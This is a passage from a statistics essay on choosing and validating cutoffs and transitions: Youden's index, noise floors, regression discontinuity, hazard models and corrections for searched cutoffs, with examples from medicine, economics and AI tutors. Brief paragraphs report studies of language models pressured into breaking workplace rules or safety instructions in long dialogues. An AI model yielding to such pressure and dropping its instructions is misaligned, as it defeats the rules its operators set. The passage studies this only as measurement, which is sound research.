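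The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. It plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible cutoff. A useless score gives a diagonal line, and a perfect one gives a curve that passes through the top left corner. Youden's index is the height of the curve above the diagonal:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

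Many researchers choose the cutoff with the highest J. It is one of ten methods that Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) list in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. For the 200 tutoring conversations, of which about 80 fail, three criteria give these results on average:

| Criterion | Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
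| Lowest cost if a miss is three times as costly | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 9 | 79 |
| Highest Youden's index | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 25 | 45 |
| Fewest errors | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 40 | 27 |

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that Youden's index (J) implies a particular ratio of costs, which depends on how common failures are, even though it gives sensitivity and specificity the same weight. In the tutor example, J is highest where the probability of failure equals the overall failure rate of 40 percent. Under the cost rule, that is the right cutoff if a miss is 1.5 times as costly as a false alarm. If the overall failure rate were 25 percent, choosing the cutoff by J would imply that a miss is three times as costly as a false alarm. At 75 percent, it would imply that a false alarm is three times as costly as a miss, even if the company's real costs were the same.

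Criteria for choosing a cutoff can disagree even when they all give sensitivity and specificity equal weight. Froud and Abel (2014), in *Using ROC Curves to Choose Minimally Important Change Thresholds*, used data from a back-pain trial to estimate how many points a patient must improve on a 24-point disability questionnaire to count as better. The standard was the patients' own ratings of their recovery. Maximising Youden's index gave a cutoff of 3 points, choosing the cutoff where sensitivity and specificity are closest together gave 4, and choosing the one nearest the top left corner of the ROC plot gave 5. Moving the cutoff from 3 points to 5 lowered sensitivity from 88 to 66 percent and raised specificity from 59 to 78 percent. A trial could therefore report quite different numbers of improved patients depending on the criterion.

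Agreement between two criteria does not show that a cutoff is real. *Predicting the occurrence of major adverse cardiac events within 30 days* (Vanniyasingam, Rodseth and colleagues, 2016) compared two methods of choosing a cutoff on data from 850 patients who had surgery on their blood vessels, 75 of whom died or had a heart attack within 30 days. The predictors were BNP and NT-proBNP, two substances that the heart releases under strain. The minimum-p method tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the smallest p-value, which then needs correcting for the number of attempts. For BNP, it gave 115.57 picograms per millilitre, and an earlier ROC analysis of the same patients had given 116. For NT-proBNP, with data from only 218 patients, the two cutoffs were 241.7 and 277.5.

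The close match for BNP is poor evidence of a transition, because the two methods can agree just as closely when there is none. In the tutor example, Youden's index for a cutoff c is J = 1.25c(1 − c). In a large sample, the usual test statistic for comparing failure rates above and below c is proportional to c(1 − c). Both are highest at 0.5 because that is the middle of the drift scores.

Giannoni and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose in a straight line from almost 0 to 15 percent. Both methods always produced an apparently optimal cutoff near the average patient. When they analysed groups of 500 patients with lower or higher risk, the cutoff moved with the group. The minimum-p method found a large step when they added one, but it also returned a cutoff when there was no step.

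Published studies of heart failure fit this pattern. Eighteen studies reported a significant cutoff for oxygen uptake, at values from 10 to 18 millilitres per kilogram per minute. The cutoffs had a correlation of 0.86 with the average uptake of each study's patients. The correlation was also 0.86 in 19 studies of BNP, but it is less informative there because in nine of them the cutoff was exactly the sample median.

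### Cutoffs set by a noise floor

Some researchers set a cutoff by measuring how much a metric varies when nothing has changed. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, do this for agents whose operator replaces the underlying model but keeps the persona, memories and rules. They count a change in behaviour as identity drift only if it is larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same model and its 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) excludes zero.

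In one study, three models received the same persona and memories and were put under pressure to break workplace rules. GLM kept to the rules in 93.8 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 percent and Gemma in 97.1 percent. Two sets of runs with the same model differed by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. The differences between GLM and Gemma (3.3 points) and between DeepSeek and Gemma (2.5 points) were larger than that, so they counted as drift, while the 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek did not.

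The floor in this experiment is less reliable than it looks because each model had only one repeat, and a small difference in one repeat doesn't mean that the next will be small. For DeepSeek, the confidence interval for the difference between repeats ran from −2.9 to 3.1 points, so an unchanged model could plausibly have moved by more than the 2.5 points that counted as drift. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, distinguishes the differences observed between reruns from the size a difference must reach before chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The result for DeepSeek and Gemma rests mainly on its own confidence interval, which starts at 0.1 and is not corrected for the number of comparisons.

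A noise floor also depends on how much data the researcher collects. Suppose an unchanged model follows the rules 95 percent of the time. If each run consists of 480 independent answers, two runs will differ by more than about 2.8 points one time in twenty. With 4,800 answers each, the figure is about 0.9 points, so the cutoff falls by two thirds although the model is the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared repeated samples of the same model in this way and found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge of the answers would have.

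Such a cutoff marks the smallest change that a particular test can detect. Medical researchers distinguish this from the smallest change that matters. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (2006), de Vet, Terwee and colleagues prefer to set the second by comparing scores with an outside standard of importance, such as patients' own judgements. Either change can be much larger than the other. *Score interpretation thresholds*, a study of a questionnaire for thyroid cancer patients, notes that on a 0-to-100 scale based on one question with four possible answers, the smallest change a patient can register is 33 points. With thousands of test conversations, however, the tutor's owners could detect a drift too small for any student to notice. They would still need the cost rule to decide whether to act on it.

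### Valid boundaries and useful ones

Psychiatrists have developed this argument in detail because they have to make diagnoses without knowing whether the conditions have natural boundaries. In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) call a diagnosis based on symptoms valid only if a zone of rarity separates it from other conditions and from health, meaning that few people have symptoms in between. They call a diagnosis useful if it provides worthwhile information about a patient's likely future or response to treatment. Validity in this sense is all or nothing, but usefulness comes in degrees and, unlike validity, depends on the purpose. For example, a narrow definition of schizophrenia is good for predicting how patients will fare, while a broader one is better for studying heredity.

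By this standard, many familiar medical boundaries are useful without being valid. Blood pressure varies continuously, with no gap between normal and high, so doctors have to set the cutoff for hypertension on practical grounds. Kendell and Jablensky say the same about diabetes.

A zone of rarity is a gap in the distribution of cases, not a jump in the outcome. Drift scores could be spread evenly while the failure rate jumps at 0.5, or they could form two clusters while the failure rate follows a smooth curve. Either pattern would give the company a reason to treat 0.5 as more than a convenient cutoff. The artificial example has neither pattern, but 0.5 could still be a sensible place to restart.

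The main objection to this view is that people come to treat useful cutoffs as natural ones. Kendell and Jablensky describe how people start to see a diagnosis in general use as something that explains the symptoms. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, warned readers not to assume sharp boundaries between disorders, but Kendell and Jablensky think its precise definitions encouraged that assumption.

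A cutoff can mislead when it is reused on a different group, as happened with oxygen uptake. After an influential study in 1991, doctors adopted 14 millilitres per kilogram per minute as a cutoff for heart transplants. Later researchers tested that value on groups of patients whose average uptake was often far from it, and many found no significant difference in survival between patients above and below it. Some then questioned whether oxygen uptake predicted survival at all, although in one of the negative studies it did once the researchers used the full range of values. A drift cutoff of 0.5 could mislead in the same way if other companies adopt it for chatbots with different failure rates and costs.

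Kendell and Jablensky reply that anyone who calls a boundary useful should say for whom, in what circumstances and for what purpose. They are right, but what happened to the warning in DSM-IV suggests that a sentence of explanation won't be enough. Wynants and colleagues make the more practical suggestion of keeping the continuous risk estimate and reporting results for several cutoffs. If the company publishes its costs and its failure rate at each drift score, someone with different costs can work out another cutoff. The company should also say that it restarts conversations once drift passes 0.5, instead of saying that the tutor "fails once drift passes 0.5".

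## What the null hypothesis has to be

If a company says that the tutor fails once drift passes 0.5, it has to rule out a steady rise in failure with drift. The usual comparison of conversations above and below the cutoff can't do that. In the artificial example, failure rises in a straight line with drift, so there is no transition, but the comparison still gives a very small p-value. A company that only states the cutoff at which it restarts conversations doesn't have to show that anything changes there.

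Suppose the analyst splits the 200 conversations at 0.5. Drift averages 0.25 in the lower half and 0.75 in the upper half, so the expected failure rates are 25 and 55 percent. She divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. The overall failure rate is 40 percent and each group has 100 conversations, so

$$z = \frac{0.55 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} = \frac{0.30}{0.069} = 4.33.$$

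If drift and failure were unrelated, chance would produce a z at least this far from zero about 15 times in a million. She is right to reject the no-association null, since failure does depend on drift. But she has learned nothing about 0.5, because other cutoffs also give small p-values:

| Cutoff | Failure rate below | Failure rate above | Difference | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0.009 |
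| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 3.97 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 4.33 | 0.000015 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 3.97 | 0.00007 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 2.60 | 0.009 |

The difference in failure rate is 30 points wherever she puts the cutoff. Conversations below a cutoff c have an average drift of c/2, and those above it average (1 + c)/2. These averages are always 0.5 apart, and half a unit of drift adds 30 points to the failure rate. Only the standard error depends on the cutoff. It is smallest when the two groups are the same size, which is why the minimum-p method tends to choose a cutoff near the middle of the data. With 2,000 conversations, z at 0.5 would be 13.7 even though there is no transition.

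Hudecová and Kirch (2025), in *Detection of Mean Changes in Partially Observed Functional Data*, met the same problem in real data. They took weekly butterfly counts from a site in England from 1993 to 2011 and tested the null hypothesis that the average seasonal pattern never changed. They used a permutation test, which shuffles the order of the years many times and counts how often a shuffled record shows a bigger change than the real one. The version designed for an abrupt change rejected the null with p-values of 0.002 or less and put the change at 2002. Hudecová and Kirch warn that this date is reliable only if the change was abrupt, and they think a smooth transition "seems more reasonable". A steady trend would also tend to put the estimated date in the middle of the record, and 2002 is the exact middle.

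Their tests designed for gradual changes gave larger p-values, from 0.009 to 0.241. All these tests have the same null of no change, and none compares an abrupt change with a gradual one, so the larger p-values don't show that the change was abrupt. The abrupt version also detects gradual changes well. In simulations with 50 complete records and a steady change that began halfway, it rejected the null 81 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the gradual version.

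### Smooth curves as the null

To test for a transition, the analyst needs a null hypothesis in which failure rises with drift. The simplest is a straight line, to which she can add a jump at 0.5:

$$P(\text{failure}) = a + bx + \beta \cdot I(x > 0.5).$$

The null is now β = 0. This is true in the artificial example, and a valid test will wrongly reject it only about 5 percent of the time. But with 200 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for β extends about 26 points either side of the estimate, because a slope and a jump both make high-drift conversations fail more often and the sample is too small to tell them apart. A non-significant β therefore wouldn't show that the curve is smooth. She would need nearly 3,000 conversations for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real jump of 10 points.

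A straight line is often the wrong smooth curve. Many relations are flat at first, then steep, then flat again, because a failure rate can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. The logistic curve has this shape:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}}.$$

The collapse in *Instruction Capacity* is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the text's length, because the odds grow as a power of that length.

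Suppose the tutor's true failure rate follows a logistic curve with a = −5 and b = 10. The rate is 27 percent at a drift of 0.4, 50 percent at 0.5 and 73 percent at 0.6, with no break anywhere. If the analyst fits a straight line plus a jump, she will find a jump of about 28 points at 0.5. With 200 conversations, the jump's expected z is about 2.3, or a p-value of about 0.02. She finds a jump only because a straight line can't fit the curve.

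The null model can also be a spline, a curve made of short cubic pieces whose level, slope and curvature match where they meet. A spline can follow gentle bends that neither a straight line nor a logistic curve can. If a model with a jump at the cutoff still fits better than both a logistic curve and a moderately flexible spline, that is much better evidence of a real transition than if it fits better than only a straight line.

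### Comparing a broken curve with a smooth one

If the analyst fixed the cutoff before seeing the data, she can compare the two curves by their likelihoods. The likelihood L of a fitted curve is the probability it gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

$$2\,(\ln L_{\text{broken}} - \ln L_{\text{smooth}}).$$

When the broken curve is the smooth one plus either a jump or a kink at a fixed cutoff, this statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5 percent of the time in large samples. If neither curve is a special case of the other, she can simulate many data sets from the fitted smooth curve, compute the statistic for each, and see how often it is at least as large as the value from the real data.

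Alternatively, she can fit both curves to part of the data, use them to predict the rest, and compare their squared errors by the Brier score. For the 200 conversations in the artificial example, the best version of each curve gives these expected values:

| Curve | Log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 40 percent | −134.60 | 0.240 |
| Step from 25 to 55 percent at 0.5 | −125.05 | 0.218 |
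| Straight line from 10 to 70 percent | −121.45 | 0.210 |

The step fits the data much better than the flat curve does, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 19.1. But the straight line, which also has two adjustable values, makes typical data about 36 times as probable as the step does. The Brier scores of the step and the line differ by less than 0.01, so in a sample this small the step will sometimes score better by chance.

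Ecologists who look for thresholds often include a straight line among the candidate models. For example, *Succession comprises a sequence of threshold-induced community assembly processes towards multidiversity* compares a curve with one break to a constant level and to a steady increase. A researcher who compared the broken curve only with a constant level would find a "threshold" in almost any trend.

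### Estimating the jump at a known cutoff

Economists have a method for measuring a jump without modelling the whole curve. It is called regression discontinuity, and they mostly use it where a rule takes effect at a known value, such as a scholarship for every student above a certain test score. *Optimal inference in a class of regression models* (2015) defines the jump as the level that the curve f approaches from above the cutoff minus the level it approaches from below:

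$$\text{jump} = \lim_{x \downarrow c} f(x) - \lim_{x \uparrow c} f(x).$$

To estimate the jump at the cutoff, the analyst picks a window around the cutoff, fits a separate straight line to the observations on each side, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. For the tutor, with a window from 0.4 to 0.6, both lines would on average reach 40 percent at a drift of 0.5, so the expected gap is zero, which is correct. But only 40 conversations fall inside the window, and the standard error is about 31 percentage points.

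A wider window contains more data but can create a false jump. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, demonstrated this with the hourly wages of about 170,000 American men aged 16 to 64. They estimated the jump at age 40, where average wages actually change smoothly. With a window of five years on each side, the estimate was −0.008 in log wages, a fall of less than 1 percent. With the full age range, it was −0.140, a fall of about 13 percent. Wages rise steeply in early adulthood and then level off, so a straight line fitted to ages 16 to 39 predicts too high a wage at 40. When Kolesár and Rothe repeatedly drew samples of 10,000 men from the full range, the usual 95 percent interval never contained the correct value of zero. Replacing the straight lines with quadratic curves almost eliminated the false jump.

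Age in years takes few distinct values, and researchers who test a model at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens have even fewer. They have no observations near the cutoff, so the result depends on how they extend the curves across the gap. Some economists try to allow for this by treating all observations with the same value as one cluster when they calculate the standard error. Kolesár and Rothe found that this made the confidence intervals less reliable when the window was narrow. With five years on each side, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 77 percent of the time. For language models, the better solution is to collect data at more lengths.

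Noise in the control variable can also cause the opposite error by hiding a real jump. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) notes that measurement error makes the observed curve smoother. Suppose the tutor's failure rate jumps from 10 to 60 percent when its true drift passes 0.5, but the drift score is typically off by 0.1 in either direction. If true drift is spread evenly, the failure rate will rise smoothly from about 18 percent at a score of 0.4 to 52 percent at 0.6. Context-length cutoffs don't have this problem because token counts have no such measurement error.

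### Breaks within a single conversation

Some researchers look for a transition inside individual conversations, with the number of turns as the control variable. In an exploratory experiment, a student ran 26 long dialogues with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of them the model had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and in the other 12 the user tried to make it violate safety instructions. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, including all 12 of the safety ones. The student classified 20 of the 21 breaks as sharp, most often around turn 10, and concluded that the model follows its instructions for a while and then abruptly stops.

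The student doesn't say what counted as a sharp break. The measurements of the model's internal activity were five turns apart, so a change spread over four turns could look like a single step. The outcome is also binary, because an answer either contains a contraction or doesn't. If a dialogue counts as broken from its first violation onwards, any break will appear to happen in a single step.

This happens even if nothing changes during the conversation. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of breaking its instructions at every turn, regardless of what came before. The chance of breaking at a given turn after holding until then is called the hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, write it as

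$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t), \qquad P(T > t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr),$$

where T is the turn of the first failure. With a constant hazard of 0.1, the chance of getting past turn t is 0.9 to the power t. About 41 percent of runs break in turns 1 to 5, 24 percent in turns 6 to 10, and 14 percent in turns 11 to 15. Each run has a clear breaking point, but no turn is special.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard as the default explanation for why agents fail at longer tasks. Under this model, an agent far into a task is as likely to fail at the next step as one that has just started, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the results of 170 tasks roughly as well as a two-parameter curve.

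Separate runs breaking at about the same turn would be stronger evidence of a transition. With a constant hazard of 10 percent, only about 12 percent of runs break in turns 9 to 11. If 18 out of 20 did, we could rule out a constant hazard. The student's report of a most common breakpoint around turn 10 is weaker evidence of this kind. With a constant hazard, the first five turns should have more breaks than any later five, but with 21 broken dialogues, more would still break in turns 6 to 10 than in turns 1 to 5 about one time in eight.

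Breaks can also cluster because of the script. If every user makes the same tempting request at turn 10, many runs will break there, and the cutoff will reflect the request rather than a change in the model. *One Battle After Another* (2025), a benchmark of long conversations with changing instructions, found that different models lost the most sessions at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, and interpreted this as a shared limit on complexity. The first drop came around the time the user's patience ran out, so it may partly reflect the benchmark's rules. The second is harder to explain, because a constant hazard would produce steadily smaller losses as fewer sessions remained. The researchers could test whether it comes from the models or the script by changing the order of the instructions and checking whether the drop stays at the same turn.

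Mixing easy and hard conversations can also make a constant hazard seem to change over time. Suppose half of all conversations have a hazard of 30 percent per turn and the other half 5 percent. At the first turn the overall hazard is 17.5 percent. By the tenth, most of the hard conversations have already failed, and the overall hazard is down to 6.5 percent, although the hazard within each conversation never changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, but gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis had found a declining one for every model. Ruiqi Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the curves behind this analysis can't establish whether the hazard declines within a task, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce exactly the same curves, and so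 can tasks whose hazards rise.

However, a mixture of constant hazards can only make the overall hazard fall, so it can't produce one that stays low for nine turns and then jumps. This is another reason clustered breaks are better evidence than sharp ones.

Li and colleagues had nine models answer questions, then pressured them in up to eight follow-up messages. They concluded that the risk of a first wrong answer is not constant over the conversation. They compared several survival models by their Brier scores on held-out conversations, which is a good way to choose between curves, but they didn't include a constant-hazard model. They also found that the effect of drift on the risk varied from turn to turn, but this doesn't show that the risk jumps at a particular turn.

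### Confounding and shuffled labels

A confounder is something that affects both the control variable and the outcome. Suppose the tutor has 100 conversations about maths and 100 about history. In maths, 80 percent of conversations have a drift above 0.5 and 60 percent fail. In history, 20 percent have a drift above 0.5 and 20 percent fail. Suppose also that drift and failure are unrelated within each subject. When the two subjects are pooled, 52 percent of the high-drift conversations still fail, compared with 28 percent of the others, and the p-value is about 0.0005.

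An ordinary permutation test would also reject the null here, because it shuffles the drift labels among all 200 conversations, which breaks the link between drift and subject. The company should shuffle the labels only within each subject. The shuffled data will show the same 24-point gap on average, so the real gap will no longer look surprising. This is called permutation within strata, where a stratum is a group of conversations with the same value of the confounder. It still tests only for an association, so it would also reject the null if there were a smooth rise within maths. To test for a jump, the company has to fit a smooth curve that allows for the subject and simulate data from it.

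Zhao used the strictest version of this idea, in which each problem is its own stratum. The problems were chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next step. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. If length made no difference, each chain would be as likely to favour the long version as the short one. Zhao therefore randomly flipped the sign of each chain's difference in success rate between the two lengths, repeated this 20,000 times, and almost never got an average difference as large as the real one.

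For Qwen3-8B, the gap came mainly from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the number of steps. In a follow-up experiment the gap was 9.5 points. Zhao attributed 11.5 points to the longer lists and 1.3 to the request for more steps, while an extra instruction reduced the gap by 3.3. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect. A cutoff in a plot of Qwen3-8B's accuracy against the number of steps would therefore probably reflect the length of the input.

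The confounder can't always be held fixed. *Keeping up with climate change*, a study of when Arctic insects and spiders emerge, looks for kinks in their response to temperature. Warm springs also melt the snow early, so the study adds the date of snowmelt to its model and checks whether the evidence for a kink disappears. The company could add the turn number to its model of drift in the same way.

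Turn number matters especially for drift measures that add up over time. Li and colleagues report that abrupt changes between one user message and the next make failure more likely, but that cumulative drift, the sum of all these changes so far, makes it less likely. A conversation that goes longer without failing has more turns in which to accumulate drift, so at least part of this effect may come from how they calculated the measure.

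### Can a smooth curve always imitate a jump?

A test can't establish a jump if its null hypothesis allows every smooth curve. *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2015) contains a proof that such a test can't detect a real jump more often than it raises a false alarm. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would therefore find a real jump at most 5 percent of the time. This is because a smooth curve can climb from 10 to 60 percent over a stretch so short that the data would almost certainly look the same as if there were a jump.

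Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, extend this result to other problems. The impossibility disappears once the researcher limits how much the curve may vary on each side of the cutoff. Kolesár and Rothe, for example, limit its second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The data can't supply the limit, so the researcher has to defend it on other grounds. *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) makes the fair point that anyone who trusts a conventional confidence interval for a jump has already assumed some limit without stating it. It recommends plotting the curves that different limits allow, so that readers can judge which are plausible.

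The sceptic is therefore right that a claim about a jump is always relative to a set of smooth curves. This matters little for most practical purposes. If failures rise from 10 to 60 percent between drift scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the company can treat that as a jump whether or not it is one mathematically. But it can't establish such a steep rise with 200 evenly spread conversations, because only about four of them fall in that range. It would need about 2,500 conversations to have 50 there.

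The developer with the company reports is in a better position because she can choose the control variable, report length. She can cut or pad her reports to any length and test several hundred between 39,000 and 41,000 tokens, with the same questions at every length. If accuracy drops by 30 points within that range, a smooth curve can fit the results only if it is nearly vertical near 40,000 tokens.

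## What changes when the cutoff was found by searching

The tests so far assume that the company chose 0.5 before it saw any data. Researchers more often try many cutoffs and keep the one that divides the data best. The best of many cutoffs tends to look impressive even if the control variable is unrelated to the outcome, so the usual p-value no longer applies.

### The minimum-p method

Cancer researchers have long used a simple search of this kind to divide patients by the level of some marker in their tumours. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes four steps:

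1. Take each observed value of the marker in turn and split the patients into those above it and those below it.
2. For each split, test whether the two groups differ in survival, and record the p-value.
3. Call the cutoff with the lowest p-value "optimal", plot survival in the two groups, and report that p-value.
4. In most cases, enter the resulting high-or-low variable into a regression with other risk factors.

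The p-value in step 3 is the probability that a single cutoff, chosen in advance, would show such a large difference by chance. But the researcher tries many cutoffs and reports the most extreme test statistic, so she needs the probability that at least one of them would show such a difference by chance. Altman puts the false-positive rate of this procedure at about 40 percent instead of 5. The error also affects step 4, where she compares a variable already tuned to these patients' survival with risk factors that nobody has tuned. The tuned variable often looks like the most important one as a result.

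Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, demonstrated the problem with data from 109 breast cancer patients. Their marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. They reassigned the marker values to the patients at random, which removed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutoff. They repeated this 100 times and found a "significant" cutoff 44 times.

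They also give a correction, which Lausen and Schumacher derived in 1992 from earlier work by Miller and Siegmund:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \varphi(z)\left(z - \frac{1}{z}\right)\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{4\,\varphi(z)}{z}.$$

Here z is the normal test statistic that corresponds to the smallest p-value, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and ε is the fraction of the data at each end in which the researcher doesn't look for a cutoff. If the smallest p-value is 0.05, then z is 1.96 and φ(z) is 0.0584. With ε = 0.1, the logarithm is ln 81, or 4.39, so

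$$p_{\text{corrected}} = 0.0584 \times 1.45 \times 4.39 + \frac{4 \times 0.0584}{1.96} = 0.37 + 0.12 = 0.49.$$

A result on the edge of significance is therefore about as surprising as a coin landing heads. Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, use a shorter approximation for ε = 0.1, namely −1.63p(1 + 2.35 ln p), which also gives 0.49. For smaller p-values, the full formula gives these results:

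| Smallest p-value in the search | Corrected p-value (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 0.000015 | 0.0006 |

The correction raised the smallest p-value in the real breast cancer data from 0.007 to 0.123. When Holländer and colleagues corrected the results from their 100 randomised data sets, the number of significant cutoffs fell from 44 to 5, which is the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level. Altman corrected the p-values for two tumour markers in a published study in the same way, and they rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06. The study had called the second marker the strongest predictor.

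The correction also depends on the range of cutoffs searched. With ε = 0.05, a smallest p-value of 0.05 is corrected to 0.62. A researcher should therefore fix the range in advance and report it.

The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, is simpler but usually too strict here. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) gives the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^k, where α is the significance level. With α = 0.05 and 100 tests, that chance is 99.4 percent. But neighbouring cutoffs are far from independent, because when the analyst moves her cutoff past one of the tutor's 200 conversations, the other 199 stay on the same side of it. With ε = 0.1 she has about 160 candidate cutoffs, but their chance of producing a false positive is only about that of 13 independent tests. Bonferroni would turn a p-value of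 0.002 into 0.32, while the formula given earlier in this section gives 0.045.

Even a correctly adjusted p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis of no association. In the artificial example, the expected z at a drift of 0.5 was 4.33. If that is the largest z in the search, the corrected p-value is still 0.0006, although there is no transition.

Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues (2006), in *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes*, say their method is most appropriate when a threshold truly exists. They recommend first plotting a smooth curve to see whether it is flat, then steep, then flat again. In their example, patients stopped taking a blood-pressure drug before surgery, and the best cutoff for predicting dangerously low pressure during the operation was nine hours since the last dose. The curve did fall between about 5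 and 15 hours, but the p-value rose from 0.020 to 0.339 after correction, so the data gave little evidence of even an association between time since the last dose and low pressure.

### A cutoff that doesn't exist under the null

R. B. Davies explained in 1977 why the usual reference tables fail when the cutoff was found by searching. In the formula for a jump, outcome = α + β · I(x > c), the null hypothesis is that β is zero. If β is zero, c has no effect on the predictions. Cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 then all describe the same flat line, and we could not distinguish them with any amount of data. The usual critical value of 3.84 for a likelihood-ratio statistic assumes that every parameter has a true value, which its estimate approaches as the data grow. Under this null, c has no true value, and its estimate falls wherever the noise looks most like a jump.

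Economists have the same problem when they ask whether the economy changed at an unknown date. Donald Andrews proposed in 1993 to compute the test statistic for every candidate date and compare the largest one with the distribution of such maxima. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) recommends leaving out the first and last 15 percent of the dates. When only one parameter may change, the largest statistic then has to exceed 12.16 to be significant at the 1 percent level, compared with 6.63 for a single date chosen in advance.

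These critical values are accurate only in large samples, so Hansen also uses a bootstrap, which generates artificial data sets. Each one keeps the real explanatory variables but has randomly drawn outcomes that contain no break. He repeats the whole search in each data set, and the p-value is the share of artificial data sets in which the largest statistic is at least as large as in the real data.

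The method used to calculate the p-value can change the conclusion. Hansen searched for a break in a model of US GDP from 1960 to 2011, allowing seven parameters to change. The largest test statistic was 27. If he had chosen the date in advance, the p-value would have been about 0.0003. Andrews's distribution gives 0.008, and the bootstrap gives 0.106. But in a separate test for a change in the variance of GDP, the bootstrap p-value was close to zero, so a strong break can remain significant after the correction.

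Andrews's critical values also require the explanatory variables to behave the same way throughout the data. An analyst who adds a jump to a sloping line violates this requirement, because she has to sort the conversations by drift score before she searches, and drift then rises steadily through the data. Hansen (2000), in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation*, notes that sorting creates such a trend and that trends alter the distribution of the test statistic, so the analyst needs to simulate her own critical values.

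### How precisely the data locate a cutoff

Hansen's main result in that paper is a confidence interval for the location of the cutoff. For every candidate c, the researcher fits the model and adds up the squared errors, S(c). The estimate ĉ is the value with the smallest sum. She then calculates

$$LR(c) = n\,\frac{S(c) - S(\hat{c})}{S(\hat{c})},$$

where n is the number of observations, and keeps every c for which this is at most 7.35. These values form a 95 percent confidence set if the errors are equally variable throughout the data. Yu (2026), in *New critical values for likelihood ratio inference of threshold regression*, shows that 7.35 is larger than necessary if the set has to be one unbroken interval, so Hansen's intervals can be wider than they need to be.

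The interval is meaningful only if there is a jump. Hansen's theory excludes kinks and does not cover smooth curves. In the artificial example, with expected values in place of random data, the interval for a step runs from about 0.20 to 0.80 with 200 conversations, from 0.41 to 0.59 with 2,000, and from 0.47 to 0.53 with 20,000. The company could keep collecting data and report ever more precise cutoffs, although the tutor has no transition. The interval narrows around 0.5 because a single step there best approximates the line.

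Hansen's GDP example shows the same danger in real data. The bootstrap test found no significant break in the model's parameters. Yet the estimated break date was the end of 1980, and one standard method gave a 90 percent interval of only three years, from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller's more cautious method, designed for small breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011.

### Scanning with a permutation test

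A permutation test avoids formulas for the distribution of the largest statistic. Ratnasingam (2026), in *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data*, gives a version for finding a change along a sequence of measurements. For the tutor, the steps would be:

1. Compare the outcomes above and below every candidate cutoff, leaving out the ends of the range. The largest test statistic is the scan statistic.
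2. Shuffle the outcomes among the conversations and leave the drift scores where they are.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled data and record the new scan statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled data sets.
5. Count the shuffled data sets whose scan statistic is at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

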